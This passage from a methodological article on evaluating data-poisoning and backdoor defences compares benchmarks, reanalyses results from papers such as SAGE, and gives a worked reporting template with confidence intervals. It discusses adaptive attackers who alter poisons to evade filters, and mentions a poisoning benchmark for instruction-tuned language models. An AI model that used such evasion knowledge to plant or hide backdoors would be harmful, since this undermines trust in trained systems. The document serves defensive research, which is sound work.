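The error also affected other papers. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite BackdoorBench and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depend on the three attacks. One is *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense*, which reports a 3.4% accuracy gain over the undefended model for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on the control, the gain was 66% of that on the poisoned model. With the corrected schedule, the control lost 0.41 points of accuracy instead.

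Subtracting the control's accuracy loss from the reported loss doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by removing the backdoor. The defence SAU lowered the BadNets model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the control's by 2.70, so subtraction would imply that removing the backdoor raised accuracy by 1.31 points, which is presumably wrong. The poisoned models started about 2 points lower, so they had less accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the two losses side by side.

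The schedule affects comparisons between attacks. WaNet could look easier to remove than BadNets just because its models had more training left. The schedule doesn't change the ranking of defences against one attack, because they all start from the same model.

A filter needs a similar control. The evaluator can run it on an unpoisoned copy of the dataset and train on what remains. Any loss of accuracy compared with training on the unfiltered copy comes from discarding clean data. *SoK* also recommends reporting how a defence affects a model when there is no attack.

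### What benchmarks hold fixed

A benchmark saves each team from having to design a protocol, but benchmarks fix different things.

| | Schwarzschild and colleagues | BackdoorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Six, with and without triggers | Sixteen backdoors |
| Budget | One number of poisons per setting | Five poisoning rates |
| Training | One recipe per setting | Shared default, with exceptions for some attacks |
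| Defences | None | Several, with 5% clean data |
| Repeats | 100 trials, or 25 in one setting | One run per published result |

The 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues also sets the same limit on pixel changes for every poison and gives all the attacks the same randomly chosen targets. It is better for ranking attacks when no filter is used, while BackdoorBench can measure how well attacks work against defences. Both test image classifiers. *PoisonForge*, which Sun, Suri and colleagues released in 2026, is a benchmark for targeted poisoning of language models trained to follow instructions.

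Schwarzschild and colleagues found no single ranking of attacks, even with most conditions fixed. The table gives success rates for four single-target attacks. In the first three rows, the defender reuses a model trained on clean data and trains only its last layer on the poisoned data.

| Setting | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known model | 22% | 33% | 85% | – |
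| CIFAR-10, unknown model | 7% | 7% | 8.5% | – |
| TinyImageNet, known model | 49% | 14% | 100% | – |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| TinyImageNet, trained from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% | 32% |

Feature Collision was clearly better than Convex Polytope on TinyImageNet with a known model, but apparently worse on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope was far behind Witches' Brew when the defender trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but ahead of it on TinyImageNet. That lead is only 11 successes against 8 in 25 trials, so it may be due to chance. A ranking should always name its setting, and a paper that averages over several settings should also publish the separate results.

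### A protocol followed for some attacks

A paper can follow a shared protocol for some attacks and not for others. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that compares each training image with 22 already-checked images, two of which are known poisons. For three single-target attacks, they used the protocol by Schwarzschild and colleagues. For four backdoor attacks, they used each attack's original code and default settings, but trained all the models with the same recipe.

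They also changed the protocol they adopted. They ran 20 trials per result instead of 100. When the defender reused an existing model on CIFAR-10, they allowed 500 poisons instead of 25 and added two looser pixel limits.

Some of the undefended results are therefore hard to compare. With the original pixel limit and training from scratch on CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew succeeded 75% of the time in the new tests and 26% in the old ones. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the new result, 15 successes in 20 trials, has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. The old figure is an average over three model designs, while Han and colleagues used only ResNet-18, the design the attacker had access to in the older benchmark. An attack that succeeded 75% of the time on ResNet-18 and almost never on the other two would average about 26%.

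Something else in training may also have affected the filtered results. Deep k-NN, one of the rival filters, removed an average of 205 images in this test, of which only 19 were poisons. Yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of the data is unlikely to have caused either change. Clean accuracy was also at least 4 points lower with each of the other four defences.

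One possible explanation is that the defended models had a different training recipe from the undefended ones. If so, some of the fall in attack success would come from the recipe, even for SAGE. The recipe wouldn't affect SAGE's recall, because the filter found 482 of the 500 poisons before the final training. Removing 205 random images and then training in the same way as for Deep k-NN would show how much the recipe contributed.

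The paper's single-target attacks and backdoors can't be ranked against each other because their success rates are measured differently. After SAGE's filtering on CIFAR-10, the single-target attacks succeeded in 0–5% of trials, and the backdoors succeeded on 13–46% of triggered test images.

Comparisons among the four backdoors are fairer, because each poisoned 1% of the data and all had the same final training. Filtering cut Narcissus's success rate from 91% to 13% and Wicked-Blended's from 94% to 46%. Wicked-Blended therefore did better against this filter, but each attack used its own default trigger, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the strength of the trigger.

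The filters also ran at different operating points. With a looser pixel limit, SAGE and a rival filter, EPIC, both reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000.

### Tuning to the protocol and adaptive attackers

A common objection is that a shared protocol encourages researchers to tune their methods to it, so a filter may do well on the benchmark's datasets and attacks but badly elsewhere. The experiments in *SoK* partly support this. On ImageNet, which few papers had used, only one defence stopped the attacks while keeping useful accuracy. But *SoK* used every defence's default settings, so some of the others might have worked if tuned for ImageNet.

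A fixed list of attacks also leaves out adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their poisons to get past it. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that got past clustering filters for which earlier papers had reported nearly perfect recall.

*SoK* says in its introduction that defences are "almost never" tested against adaptive attackers, but its count finds that about 58% of the papers consider one. Considering an adaptive attacker may not mean running an attack. Han and colleagues, for example, discuss how someone might evade SAGE, perhaps by making the poisons less alike, but leave the experiments to future work.

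Evaluators can answer both objections by keeping the shared protocol and adding an adaptive test. The protocol makes results comparable, and the adaptive test shows whether a filter still works when someone is trying to defeat it. An adaptive result alone would be a poor basis for comparing papers because it depends on the skill and effort of the attack's designers.

The adaptive test should change only the poisons. If the attacker also gets a larger budget, a higher success rate could come from the extra poisons. The evaluator should state what the attacker knows, such as the filter's code but not the examples used to calibrate it. All attacks in a ranking should get the same number of attempts; otherwise the ranking partly measures effort. The evaluator should choose the best version of each attack in preliminary runs and score it in new ones, for the same reason that thresholds have to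 be chosen before the test.

The evaluator also needs results without the filter, since changes that hide the poisons may weaken the attack. If the adaptive attack fails, the evaluator has learned only that this attempt didn't work.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

Differences between attacks can be smaller than differences between runs of the same attack. *SoK* ran BadNets ten times against each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

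An attack can also fail without any defence. Using BackdoorBench's setup for WaNet, Xu and colleagues got a strong backdoor in only 8 of 11 runs, with success rates of 94–99%. In the other three, the rates were 37%, 64% and 75%. An evaluator who ran the attack only once, with a filter, might credit the filter with stopping a backdoor that would have been weak anyway.

Testing more images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. With 9,000 triggered images and a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point, but it applies only to the one model tested. Another training run could give 20% or 40%. The confidence interval for an attack should therefore be calculated from the variation between runs.

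For a ranking, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the attacks. If both attacks have the same target and clean data in each run, and *d* is the difference between their success rates in a run, the 95% interval over *n* runs is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *d̄* is the average difference, *s_d* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* is about 2.1 for 20 runs and 2.8 for five. Matching the runs can make the interval narrower, but Xu and colleagues found that using the same seed for the poisoned and control models didn't do so.

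This formula works badly for single-target attacks that nearly always fail or succeed. When SAGE reduced an attack to no successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate was still about 14%.

### A completed reporting template

Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants to rank two backdoor attacks. Attack C is the one from the earlier sections. Attack D is less effective per poison, but the filter catches fewer of its poisons. The first part of the template records the conditions.

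| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 100,000 photographs in ten equal classes; poisons replace clean photographs |
| Model and training | ResNet-18; 20 passes; same learning-rate schedule with and without the filter |
| Attacker's knowledge | Model design and classes, but not the filter |
| Targets | Same randomly drawn target class for both attacks in each run |
| Limits on poisons | Same pixel limit and trigger size |
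| Budgets | 500 and 2,000 poisons |
| Filter settings | None; 2% false-positive rate (original); 10% (stricter) |
| Success | Share of 9,000 triggered photographs assigned to the target class |
| Repeats | 20 runs, each with new poisons, filtering and training |
| Control | Unpoisoned dataset with the same filter and training |

The second part gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is C's success rate minus D's, in percentage points.

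| Poisons | Filter | Survivors, C / D | Attack C | Attack D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 500 / 500 | 85% (82 to 88) | 50% (45 to 55) | +35 (29 to 41) |
| 500 | Original | 50 / 250 | 30% (26 to 34) | 22% (19 to 25) | +8 (3 to 13) |
| 500 | Stricter | 10 / 200 | 1% (0 to 2) | 17% (14 to 20) | −16 (−19 to −13) |
| 2,000 | None | 2,000 / 2,000 | 96% (95 to 97) | 90% (88 to 92) | +6 (4 to 8) |
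| 2,000 | Original | 200 / 1,000 | 66% (61 to 71) | 74% (70 to 78) | −8 (−14 to −2) |
| 2,000 | Stricter | 40 / 800 | 25% (21 to 29) | 66% (62 to 70) | −41 (−47 to −35) |

Without a filter, C is the better attack at both budgets. At the original filter setting, C is better with 500 poisons, but D is better with 2,000. D is also better with 500 poisons if the filter is made stricter. A paper that tested only one budget at one setting could have reported either attack as the better one.

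The number of runs matters most where the attacks are close. With five runs and the same variation, the interval around the 8-point difference at 500 poisons would be about −5 to 21, and the evaluator couldn't tell which attack was more effective. Even with 20 runs, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of six independent 95% intervals misses the true difference.

Suppose the control's accuracy is 94.2% without the filter, 94.1% with the filter at its original setting and 93.4% at the stricter one. The stricter setting would then reduce accuracy by 0.8 points even without an attack.

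In the adaptive test, both attackers study the filter's code and get the same number of attempts. With 500 poisons at the stricter setting, C's success rate rises from 1% to 20% (16 to 24) and D's from 17% to 21% (18 to 24). The difference, C minus D, is −1 point (−6 to 4), so D no longer has a clear lead. Without a filter, the adapted version of C succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 85% for the original, so C's attacker would use it only if they expected the defender to filter the data.
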